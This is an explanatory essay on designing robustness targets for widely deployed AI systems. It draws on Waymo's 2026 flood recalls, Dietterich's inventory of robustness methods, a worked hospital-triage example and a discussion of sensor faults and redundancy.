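# Robustness as a design goal for AI systems that affect many people

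## What robustness means and why wide use demands more of it

An AI system is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when conditions differ from those its designers planned for. The difference may be bad weather, a new hospital, a changed population or a deliberate attack. Most AI systems learn their behaviour from past data, which may not resemble the conditions in which they are later used. Robustness matters most for systems in wide public use, such as self-driving taxis, programs that predict which patients will fall ill, and language-model agents that carry out tasks for users.

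On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. This seems to be the San Antonio incident described in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, in which floodwater swept an empty Waymo into a creek. All 3,791 vehicles in the recall shared the defect. As an interim fix, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain the same day, meaning the set of conditions (places, weather, users, tasks) in which a system is approved to work. It kept the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. Three weeks later, the regulator's acknowledgement, NHTSA's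 *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), still listed the permanent fix as under development.

On 20 May another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck. The National Weather Service had not yet issued a flash-flood alert, TTNews reported, and Waymo uses those alerts to plan its operations. So the fix depended on alerts that could arrive too late. The company stopped service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, with San Antonio already closed.

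The cars also made the opposite mistake. In Austin in early May, a Waymo stalled at water on the road while human drivers in the next lane went through without difficulty, Traffic Technology Today reported. On 18 November, several of the cars jammed traffic on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company paused service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). One car stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get around it, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). A rule to stop at any standing water would have fixed the April defect but caused more failures like these.

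### Robustness and its neighbours

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep a stated level of performance, within a stated tolerance, under stated changes in its inputs or surroundings. Without these details, a claim of robustness can't be tested. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, uses a looser international definition, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which a vendor can meet by choosing the circumstances. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) notes that existing frameworks each handle one part of the problem, such as outliers, noise or gradual drift in the data. A system that copes with noise may still fail under drift, so a buyer learns little from a claim of robustness that doesn't specify which changes it covers.

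*Machine Learning Testing* (2019) measures robustness by the difference between E(S) and E(δ(S)), where E(S) is how often a system S gives correct results and δ(S) is the same system after some disturbance to its data, its learning program or the underlying software. A smaller difference means a more robust system.

An example with invented numbers shows how robustness differs from accuracy. Suppose program A reads 95% of scans correctly in the hospital that supplied its training data and 80% in another hospital, while program B reads 90% and 88% correctly. A is more accurate in the first hospital, but B is more robust because it loses only 2 points in the move, while A loses 15. With a tolerance of five points, only B passes. The definition also needs a stated level of performance, because a program that guesses at random loses nothing when it moves and would otherwise count as perfectly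 robust.

Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, according to the international standard behind NIST's wording, as quoted in Metaverse Law's *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*. A car that drives for ten years in dry weather without a fault is reliable, but its record doesn't show how it would perform in a flood.

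In NIST's framework, as arc42's *NIST AI RMF* summarises it, a safe system avoids unacceptable risks to health, safety and property. A robotaxi locked in its garage is very safe, but it carries no passengers. A robotaxi can also perform consistently in every storm and still be dangerous if its makers measure performance only by punctuality.

Security concerns people who mean harm. It overlaps with robustness when those people attack through the system's inputs, for example by altering a road sign so that a car misreads it. Stealing a company's model or training data breaches security but does not affect robustness. Fog can cause a car to misread a sign without any attacker, which is a problem of robustness only.

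### Sensing, learning and decision making

An AI system's work has three stages. Sensing records the world as data, such as a camera frame, a blood test result or the text of a web page an agent has opened. Learning fits a model to past data, and the model then interprets new data from the sensing stage. Decision making chooses an action, such as braking, alerting a nurse or sending a payment.

This division helps locate a fault. In the April flood, sensing and interpretation evidently worked, since according to Waymo the car detected the water and the risk that it could not cross. The fault lay in the decision to continue slowly, which better cameras would not have prevented.

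Errors often start in one stage of a system and carry through to later ones. For example, rain on a self-driving car's camera lens might blur the ripples in brown floodwater, so that the image shows a smooth grey surface. A model trained mostly on dry streets then labels the surface wet asphalt with 97% confidence. The planner slows the car and continues, which is the right response to wet asphalt, and the car drives into the water. The uncertainty was lost because the image carried no sign that the lens was wet, and the model calculated its confidence as though the image were clear. When each stage passes on only its best guess, later stages have no way to recover from a mistake.

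A system's decisions also affect what it can learn, because they determine what data it collects. A fleet that is kept off the road whenever rain is likely collects no data on floods. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, said in a TTNews story that Waymo needs data on these situations, which probably means a lot of driving, some of it with a human at the wheel. The cautious fallback (what a system does when it can no longer be trusted to carry on) protects people today, but it leaves the model no better prepared for the next storm unless the company gets the data some other way.

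### How conditions depart from the plan

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The standard mathematical guarantees of machine learning hold only when both come from the same source. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case from his laboratory at Oregon State University. To help monitor the health of rivers, his team trained a vision system to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, and it did well on a separate set of test photographs. But real samples from a stream net also contain leaves, twigs and species outside those groups. The classifier assigned every possible image to one of the 54 groups, so it would label any twig as an insect.

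The obvious fix was to let the system abstain when its confidence was low. When the threshold was set to balance the two kinds of error, the system rejected more than 20% of the insects it knew and accepted more than 20% of the objects it didn't know, rates Dietterich called unacceptably high. In a later experiment with images of letters, his group placed a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs in front of the classifier. The detector did better than a confidence score, but to miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. These figures are old, but anyone who builds such a filter still has to trade missed novelties against false alarms.

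An adversary is someone who deliberately chooses inputs to make a system fail. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates two points of attack. After training, an attacker can alter an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it. During training, an attacker can slip in poisoned data that shifts the model's dividing lines gradually and unnoticed. Average error rates are not informative about either attack, because a flaw that affects one random input in a million is negligible only until somebody finds that input and uses it every time. *Machine Learning Testing* distinguishes robustness around one particular input from robustness across all inputs. Because an adversary needs only one weak spot, good results around a few test inputs are little evidence that a system can withstand attack.

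A further distinction, central to Dietterich's address, is between known and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain features of the world that the system's model represents. The depth of a sheet of water can be one, if the software can assign it a range of values. Unknown unknowns are features that the model leaves out, as the insect classifier left out twigs. A system can calculate how to hedge against known unknowns, but it cannot do this for features missing from its model, and it often has no signal that anything is wrong.

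### Dietterich's inventory of 2017

Dietterich gave the address in 2016 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and it appeared in print the following year. Developers were then starting to put AI into cars, surgery, stock trading, power grids and weapons, and he argued that the technology was not robust enough for any of them. He listed five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: errors by its human operators, misspecified goals, cyberattacks, errors in its model of the world, and aspects of the world that the model omits. A passenger who tells a car to reach the airport as soon as possible, for example, has misspecified the goal, because the passenger does not want the car to run people over. Dietterich cared most about the omitted aspects, because that problem would remain after engineers had dealt with the other four.

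Why not simply build a complete model? Dietterich gave two reasons. One is that nobody can list everything an action depends on. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, and it also needs there to be no potato in the tailpipe. Nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. The other reason concerns data. As a rough summary of learning theory he wrote that

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data.

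If a model becomes ten times as complex, it needs about ten times the data to keep the same error rate, and a model of everything would need an impossible amount. He concluded that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

The first reason still looks sound, and it is enough to support the conclusion. The second looks weaker now, at least if we measure complexity by counting a model's parameters, because very large neural networks generalise much better than the formula would then suggest.

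The rest of the address is a catalogue of eight ideas then in circulation. Four deal with known unknowns:

1. Robust optimisation: pick the plan that does best when an imagined opponent may worsen its assumptions, up to a fixed budget. With no budget, the opponent can ruin every plan.
2. Regularisation: penalise complicated models during training, so that they do not merely memorise their examples.
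3. Risk-sensitive objectives: maximise the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth, and accept a lower ceiling in return.
4. Robust inference: carry uncertainty about the probabilities themselves through the reasoning, and favour conclusions that further evidence is unlikely to overturn.

The other four deal with unknown unknowns:

5. Detecting model failure: check whether an input looks unfamiliar before acting on the model's answer.
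6. Causal models: learn what causes what, because causes carry over to new settings better than correlations do.
7. Portfolios: keep several methods for the same job. SATzilla, a program that chooses among solvers for logic problems, solved 92% of one benchmark within the time limit, against 80% for the best single solver.
8. Expanding the model: give the system more knowledge, and keep testing it, because each addition can bring in an error that spreads.

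The first four ideas all assume an imagined opponent, and they protect a system only within the budget the designer gave that opponent. The eighth idea has advanced the most since Dietterich wrote. He complained that the systems of his day had a model of "almost nothing", which is not true of current language models. But more knowledge does not guarantee robustness. The April flood was a known unknown, in that the car's software represented the danger, and the car drove into the water anyway.

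In his later slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich added sensor failures and breakdowns in the human teams around a system to the list, and looked for lessons in organisations such as air traffic control. This version is a good checklist of what can go wrong, but it is too broad for a pass-or-fail test because it requires a system to stay "safe and successful" without specifying how successful, or through how much disturbance.

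### What wide use adds

A program that errs once in 100,000 decisions would seem nearly perfect to most of its users. At 10 million decisions a day, it makes 100 errors a day, or about 36,500 a year. It would have to be a hundred times more reliable to make only one error a day. Small trials will not reliably reveal the problem. A pilot that handles 1,000 decisions a day for three months has roughly a 40% chance of finishing without an error, and its sponsors would then naturally report a clean record.

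That arithmetic treats errors as random, but they often are not. Many sites use the same model and share its weaknesses, so a year's worth of errors may occur during a few storms. When one human driver misjudges a flood, the mistake does not carry over to other drivers. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Dietterich had raised the same concern about weapons, warning that a flaw copied across a whole force of robots could be devastating.

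People also adjust to a system once it is common. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always give way may step into the road more freely. Job applicants who work out which phrases raise their score in a screening program will use them. The system's wide use then causes the data it receives to drift away from the data it was trained on. A trial with a few hundred users is unlikely to show this drift, because few people have yet had a reason to change their habits.

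Finally, many of the people at risk never chose the product. A passenger who distrusts robotaxis can call another cab, but the San Francisco drivers who had to steer into deeper water had no such option. The child whom a Waymo struck near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 had no such option either. Federal regulators were still investigating that collision in May, according to TTNews. These people are missing from ordinary commercial feedback because they leave no ratings and cancel no subscriptions. A company that judges its system by rider satisfaction could record high scores throughout a failure of this kind, so the performance it promises to maintain has to include what happens to everyone else on the road.

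## How to write a robustness target

A robustness target is a testable statement of what must hold, under which changes, with how much loss allowed and at what confidence. "The car copes with heavy rain" is not a target, because two honest engineers could test the same car and disagree about whether it passed. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, set out what a claim of robustness has to fix: the thing that must stay stable, the thing that changes, how far it may change, and how much instability is tolerable. As a formula:

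for every m in D: d(T, T after do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is what must stay stable, usually the system's performance. M is what changes, such as the make of an X-ray machine, and D is the set of changes that count. The function d measures the gap between performance before and after a change, and α is the largest gap allowed. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that someone changes only M. Comparing a hospital that has the new machine with one that has the old wouldn't isolate the machine's effect, because their patients probably differ too.

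Under this definition, a single bad case within D makes the claim false, however unlikely that case is, and cases outside D do not affect it. D cannot include everything, because every model does badly on some data.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, built on this account for products covered by the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness without giving a number. They define robustness by which aspects of performance must remain stable ("robustness of what"), which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what") and the environment in which it operates. They object to definitions like the one in Europe's adopted technical report on neural networks, which refers to maintaining performance under any circumstances, something no system could do. Neither account's definition covers how sure a tester must be or who decides,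 and a target for wide public use needs both.

### The parts of a target

A robustness target should first specify the system, not just the model, and its operating domain. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) points out that safety belongs to the whole system, including its backups and the people who oversee it, so a model can meet its own target and still be part of a dangerous product.

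For language models, the operating domain includes tasks and conversation lengths as well as places. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) drafts a specification for an imagined pharmacy chatbot. It covers conversations of up to 12 turns about over-the-counter medicines, including typing errors, gaps in the patient's history and questions about drugs that don't exist. The chatbot must refuse requests for prescription drugs. The paper's other example, a program that drafts reports on MRI scans, has to handle images from the four leading scanner makers but may refuse an image of poor quality. The target must also limit refusals, because otherwise the program could refuse every difficult scan and score very well on the rest. A robotaxi company could likewise improve its record by shrinking its operating domain after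 each failure. Waymo was right to narrow its domain after the April flood, but a target has to fix the domain before the test, and any later change requires a new target.

The target should next specify the performance that must hold. Tamponi and colleagues contrast two video systems. A filter that picks out videos suitable for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is suitable, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shoplifting detector may need high recall, meaning that it catches most shoplifters, though it will also raise some false alerts. If the filter were judged on recall instead, it could pass while showing children harmful videos. The tester has to record the chosen measure under ordinary conditions first, so that there is a baseline for calculating any loss.

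The list of changes depends on the use at least as much as on the technology. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers, both neural networks of the same broad type. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its testers attacked it with six kinds of deliberately altered image. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tried it on American ones. Both teams compared the same accuracy score before and after the change, but neither would have learned much from the other's test about the kind of change it was studying.

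*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts 274 papers into eight concepts that a clinical team can use as a starting list: altered inputs, missing data, wrong labels, rare outcomes, the choice of input features, choices made in training, new populations or settings, and deliberate attacks. Altered inputs, missing data, new populations or settings, and attacks can all occur after release, so a target should address each of them or give a reason for leaving it out. The other four mostly concern how developers built the tool. According to the review, patients mainly encounter changes in inputs, while developers mainly encounter variation in training. Developers who draw up a list alone will probably focus on the problems they see themselves.

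Few medical models have been tested against such a list. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) and found no robustness assessment for about 31% of them. For a third, the evidence was consistent performance on several datasets. This is weak evidence because nobody usually knows how the datasets differ, and therefore which changes the model can handle. Only about 10% had results from external sites, and 6% from deliberately shifted data.

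A target also has to specify whether changes come one at a time or together. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) defines each requirement as a performance plus a set of conditions. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under every condition in a named list. The paper's list of camera problems has five categories. The category for problems in use, such as knocks, dirt and scratches, gives 108 combinations, and the others give 72, 36, 12 and 24. If every combination in one category could occur with every combination in the rest, there would be about 80 million. Single changes take much less work to test, but changes such as a scratched lens and low sun can easily occur together.

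A robustness target should state the unit for the tolerated loss. If detection falls from 90% to 87%, a supplier can correctly describe this as a loss of 3 points or a 3% decline, and a patient group can correctly describe it as a 30% rise in missed cases, from 10 in every hundred to 13. The size of the tolerated loss should depend on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much smaller loss in a clinical tool than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

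A robustness target needs a confidence level as well as a limit on loss, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a target permits failure under at most 1% of random disturbances. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that no finite number of trials can establish this exactly. The target therefore also needs to specify how sure the tester must be that the true rate is within the limit, as in "at most 1% failures, with 95% confidence". The confidence level determines how many test cases the tester needs.

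Finally, a target should name who decides and who bears the consequences when the system fails. In Britain the transport secretary will decide whether self-driving cars may use the roads, guided by a statement of safety principles that is still in draft. The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence received 80 responses, according to its summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Insurers sent nine, safety and road-user groups eleven, and developers and manufacturers seven. Disability groups sent none, although a blind pedestrian depends more than most people on how a driverless car behaves at a crossing.

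### Four measures and when they fit

Let f(s) stand for a system's performance under condition s, and let S be the list of conditions. The most familiar measure is the average:

average performance = sum over s in S of w(s) × f(s)

Here w(s) is the weight of condition s, and the weights add up to 1. An average fits when failures are small and a gain in one condition can make up for a loss in another. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven measures used in planning for an uncertain future. Its example of a case for averaging is stream restoration, where a planner may want the largest overall ecological benefit. The result depends heavily on the weights, which can match how often each condition occurs or, if nobody knows that, be equal.

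The worst-case measure takes only the lowest figure:

worst-case performance = minimum over s in S of f(s)

A worst-case target fits when one failure would be a disaster, such as a city running out of water, or when an adversary chooses the condition. Its drawback is that the most extreme condition on the list determines the whole result, so designers may give up a lot of ordinary performance to guard against something that hardly ever happens. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against worst-case inputs as overly conservative for this reason.

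Worst-group performance is performance on the group of people or conditions where the system does worst:

worst-group performance = minimum over g of a(g)

where a(g) is the accuracy or detection rate within group g. This measure protects against changes in the mix of users. If group g makes up a share p(g) of the population, overall performance is the sum of p(g) × a(g). An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so overall performance stays at or above the worst-group figure whatever the shares become. A hospital whose patients grow older each year keeps this guarantee, provided that each age group stays much the same inside. When the researchers behind *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of bird photographs, most existing methods lost a notable amount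 of worst-group accuracy.

The measure also has practical difficulties. Testers must know who belongs to which group, as *ProME* (2026) notes, and many organisations don't record this. Testers also can't watch just one vulnerable group, because the worst group changes from model to model. In four-group evaluations reported in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the group most often in last place was last only 30–41% of the time, compared with 25% for an even split. Some published "worst-group" scores are also averages. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) averages the worst group's score for each attribute. If the worst groups scored 91% by sex, 88% by age and 82% by language, the average would be 87%, and the tool would appear to meet an 85% floor even though the worst language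 group fell below it.

The remaining measure is the probability of exceeding a loss limit:

P(L > ℓ) ≤ κ

The target requires that the loss L, under a condition drawn at random, has at most a probability κ of exceeding the limit ℓ. Zhao's version for a single input is the share of random disturbances, up to a given size, that leave the model's answer unchanged. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) instead fixes the probability and calculates the smallest loss limit that holds with that probability. A probabilistic target suits natural disturbances, such as noise and weather, but not attacks, because an adversary does not pick inputs at random. The probability also does not measure how bad the failures are, so where they might be severe, the target should also limit the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

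A system can pass by some of these measures and fail by others. Suppose a program detects 97% of pedestrians on clear days (70% of the year), 92% in rain (20%), 85% in fog (9%) and 40% in heavy snow (1%). Over the year, it detects 78% of wheelchair users, who are 1% of pedestrians.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 90%, weighted by how common each condition is | 94% | Pass |
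| Average of at least 90%, all conditions weighted equally | 78.5% | Fail |
| At least 80% in the worst condition | 40% | Fail |
| At least 85% for the worst group of pedestrians | 78% | Fail |
| Detection below 80% on no more than 5% of days | 1% of days | Pass |

If the operator takes snow out of the operating domain, the program passes every rule except the one for groups. It still fails that rule because keeping the cars off the road on snowy days does little for wheelchair users, who are also out in all other weather.

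Real systems show similar reversals. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares seven ways of combining several models into one, at eleven sizes of distribution shift. The method that scored best without any shift fell from 78.6 to 66.7 under the full shift. Two others tied at 77.6 without any shift, but under the full shift one fell only to 72.0 and the other fell to 61.7. With a tolerance of six points, all seven methods pass at the smallest shift and only one passes at the largest, so a list of changes has to include their sizes.

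McPhail and colleagues explain when the choice of measure matters. If one option beats another under every condition, all the measures rank the two in the same order. The rankings can differ when each option does better under some conditions, and the choice of measure is then partly a choice about whose bad outcomes count most. For a system that affects many people, writing several measures into the target as separate clauses is safer than combining them into one score.

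### Where to set the level

A measure still needs a number, and aviation uses an absolute failure rate. Regulators accept a fault that would probably destroy a large airliner only if they expect it to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The best argument for an absolute rate is that it isn't lowered to match whoever does the job now. Several respondents to DfT's call for evidence argued that the public expects far more of a self-driving car than of a human driver, as it does of trains and aircraft.

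It is hard to show that a system meets a target failure rate. Aviation's figures rely heavily on parts with known failure rates and on independent backups. A learned model's failure rate depends on its inputs, so the same model can have one rate in Phoenix and another in San Francisco. The choice of unit also matters. Zhao distinguishes failures per hour, for systems that run continuously, from failures per demand, for systems that act only when needed. An emergency brake that fails half the times it is needed could still have a tiny hourly failure rate, because drivers rarely need it.

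The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and a draft UN regulation uses almost the same words. The argument for this benchmark is that people already expect this of one another. It is also stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the benchmark and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it unambitious and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it. According to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, the final principles should go to Parliament next year.

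Nobody has a crash rate for a careful and competent driver. People in the government's workshops described such a driver by behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, rather than by crash rates. The Dutch vehicle authority has come closer to a definition, describing someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. But a car could show all the right behaviours in a test and still fail in ways no competent person would, and good behaviour in a test doesn't establish how often the car will fail on the road.

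Another option is to require an improvement on the present system. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also aims for roads to be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them. The case for this is strong because the number of people hurt is what matters to the public, and more people die if a safer system is held back until it is nearly perfect. The consultation paper cites Waymo's research, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers.

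Total harm can fall while some people are harmed more. Suppose that 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and that a new system cuts this to 60, with 25 in cars and 35 on foot. Deaths have fallen by 40%, but the city has become more dangerous for pedestrians. The system must also be compared with human drivers in the same conditions. Some respondents told DfT that statistics on human drivers aren't broken down by operating domain, such as road type or weather, so a car that drives only in good weather could appear safer than human drivers whose record includes icy nights.

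British safety law often requires that a risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than the added safety is worth. This rule is especially useful because it still applies after a system has beaten every benchmark. If a cheap feed of rainfall data would keep robotaxis out of floods, the company would have to add it, even if its cars already crash less often than human drivers. But ALARP doesn't set a pass mark until somebody puts a value on the harm, and the company usually knows the costs much better than the regulator does.

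ALARP therefore seems a good extra duty above a fixed minimum, but a poor choice as the only standard. Comparisons with people or present practice are most useful for setting that minimum. If a hospital finds that its nurses detect 88% of urgent cases, it can write "at least 90%" into the target, so nobody has to argue after an accident about what a competent nurse would have done.

### A triage tool, worked in full

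Suppose a hospital wants software that reads the notes and measurements a nurse takes when a patient arrives, and flags the urgent cases. Its core requirement is that the tool detect at least 90% of urgent cases, lose at most 3 points under each listed change, and fall below 85% for no patient group. Written out, the target might read:

*Version 3 of the tool, for adults at first assessment in the emergency department, must meet each of these limits with 95% confidence:*

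- *It detects at least 90% of urgent cases under ordinary conditions.*
- *It loses at most 3 percentage points of detection under each of six changes, one at a time.*
- *It detects at least 85% of urgent cases in each of eight patient groups, under ordinary conditions and under each change.*
- *It flags at most 30% of non-urgent patients in any of these conditions.*

*An urgent case is a patient who dies, enters intensive care or needs an emergency operation within 24 hours. The hospital's safety board, which includes patients, decides whether the tool passes.*

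The six changes could be a missing temperature reading, a different make of blood-pressure monitor, notes full of abbreviations, a winter flu peak, a move to a second named hospital, and patients who exaggerate their symptoms to be seen sooner. The eight groups could be four age bands, women and men, and patients with and without an interpreter. The fourth limit is an addition to the core requirement, needed to rule out a tool that flags every patient. Such a tool would detect 100% of urgent cases in every group under every change, but it would be useless.

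Now suppose that the tool detects 930 of 1,000 urgent cases under ordinary conditions, or 93%, which passes the first limit. Of those 1,000 patients, 100 needed an interpreter, and the tool detected 82 of them, so it falls 3 percentage points below the group floor. This failure is hard to see in the overall rate. With the same results for the other 900 patients, the tool could have missed 48 of the 100 who needed an interpreter and still reached 90% overall.

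At the second hospital, detection falls by 4 points to 89%, so the tool fails there too. But a rival tool that detects 90% of cases at the first hospital and 87.5% at the second loses only 2.5 points and passes, although it finds fewer urgent patients at both. If the board cares only about these two hospitals, it should replace the loss limit with a floor, say 87% under each change. If the tool will spread to many hospitals, the target should probably include both a floor and a loss limit, because a large drop suggests the tool relies on something peculiar to the first hospital, and it may do worse still at a third.

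The confidence clause can reject good tools. The target amounts to 70 separate checks: one for overall detection, six for losses, 56 for groups and seven for false alarms. Because a tool must pass them all, requiring 95% confidence on each keeps the chance of approving a tool that truly breaks any limit at 5% or less. However, a tool with a 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 70 only about 3% of the time if the checks were independent. The checks overlap, so the real chance is higher, but a supplier would still need to beat most of the limits comfortably.

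Each clause closes a gap that the others leave open:

| If the target omits | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|
| The version and operating domain | Whether a pass covers children, or next year's software |
| The definition of an urgent case | Which patients count as missed; a narrower definition can raise the score and help nobody |
| The 90% level | How good the tool must be overall, beyond the 85% that the group floor implies |
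| The list of changes | What the 3 points refer to; the supplier can pick something mild |
| The 3-point limit | How far a good tool may fall; one that starts at 96% could lose 11 points |
| The 85% floor | Who the missed patients are |
| The limit on false alarms | Whether the tool sorts patients at all |
| The confidence level | How much luck can count; nine detections in ten cases would be a pass |
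| The decision maker | What happens when the tool fails a check |

The board should settle that last point before it sees any results. With the tool above, it could refuse approval until the supplier fixes the problem. Or it could narrow the operating domain by approving the tool for most patients and having a nurse instead of the tool assess those who need an interpreter. That would protect these patients from the tool's mistakes, but they would also miss any benefit it brings to everyone else.

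## Keeping perception reliable when sensors and inputs degrade

Perception is the part of an AI system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian 40 metres ahead, walking left". Robotaxis use three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture of nearby surfaces. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. All of them can deliver bad data, and the description will then be wrong even if the model interprets the data correctly.

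### How inputs go wrong

| Fault | Example | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog, snow or dust in the air | Faint or missing objects |
| Glare | Low sun, oncoming headlights | White areas without detail |
| Dirt | Mud or salt on a lens | A blurred patch that stays put while the scene moves |
| Occlusion | A leaf on the sensor, a van in front of a child | Nothing from behind the obstacle |
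| Miscalibration | A knock that turns a camera by one degree | A sharp image with everything slightly out of place |
| Component failure | A loose cable, an ageing chip | Frozen, late or missing frames |
| Spoofing | A laser aimed at a lidar, an altered road sign | Objects that don't exist, or real ones in disguise |
| New equipment or protocol | A hospital's new scanner or different settings | Normal-looking scans with different contrast or grain |

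Subtle faults are usually worse than obvious ones. Software can immediately detect that a dead camera has stopped sending frames. A camera turned by one degree still sends sharp frames, but a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres out of place, which may put them on the pavement when they are in the road. Even a working sensor can cause errors. A hospital's new scanner may produce better images than the old one, but a model trained on the old images may mistake the finer grain for disease. Language-model agents have the same problem when a document-to-text converter drops a minus sign, because the resulting number is wrong but looks valid.

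NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to Tesla, separates conditions that a car's equipment can counter from those it can't. Wipers deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness, but no equipment on the car removes fog or airborne dust. For the first kind, cleaning equipment can do part of the work of keeping perception reliable. Waymo (2025), for example, describes an automatic cleaning system with heating for winter driving. In fog and dust, the perception system has to stay reliable without that help.

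### From a list of faults to requirements

Engineers can turn such a list into requirements using situation coverage, in which they identify the situations a system can encounter and write a requirement for each. Shahbeigi and colleagues, whose counts of camera problems appeared in the last section, apply this method in three stages.

One method begins with an existing catalogue of thirty factors that can impair a car's camera. It covers differences between cameras, ageing, damage in use, the environment, and interference from the rest of the car, such as a curved windscreen or an unstable power supply. Experts record how each factor affects the image, since some change the brightness of pixels and others change their position. Each factor then gets two or three states, such as normal, low and high, and a note of any other factor that tends to accompany it. For example, obstructions and scratches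 on a lens often occur together.

The next stage lists every combination of states in a grid, except contradictory ones, and in the last stage each row becomes a requirement. An engineer can then spot gaps by finding rows that no test covers.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments, and its expert ratings are illustrative. Anyone who adopts the method should change some details. It rates a scratch "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians through a "high" scratch contradicts itself. A physical scale, such as the share of the lens affected, avoids this. The method also drops factors that only delay or lose frames, because they don't change the image's content. But a car at 40 mph covers about 9 metres in half a second, so a frame that arrives half a second late shows a pedestrian about 9 metres farther away than they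 are. The paper's table of 22 factors has rows for low light and for a saturated sensor, which would include glare, but none for fog, rain or airborne dust.

Distance is a practical unit for requirements in those conditions. A car at 65 mph that starts to brake after half a second and slows by 6 metres per second every second needs about 85 metres to stop. The system could therefore be required to detect a stopped car from at least 85 metres away in any fog in which it is allowed to drive at 65 mph. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the greatest distance at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

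### What a second sensor adds

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. Suppose that two sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

Failures are seldom fully independent. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several components at once, as when a splash of mud covers two cameras. If p is each sensor's chance of failing in an hour and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

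chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 1 in a million. The total is roughly 5 in 100,000, about fifty times the figure for independent sensors. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have two double failures every day, rather than the one every 25 days expected with independent sensors.

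Since the shared failures make up nearly all of the total, the usual remedy of adding another sensor does very little:

| Design | Times per million hours that every sensor fails |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three sensors, 5% of failures shared by all three | 50 |
| Two sensors, 1% of failures shared | 11 |
| Two sensors, each ten times more reliable, 5% shared | 5 |

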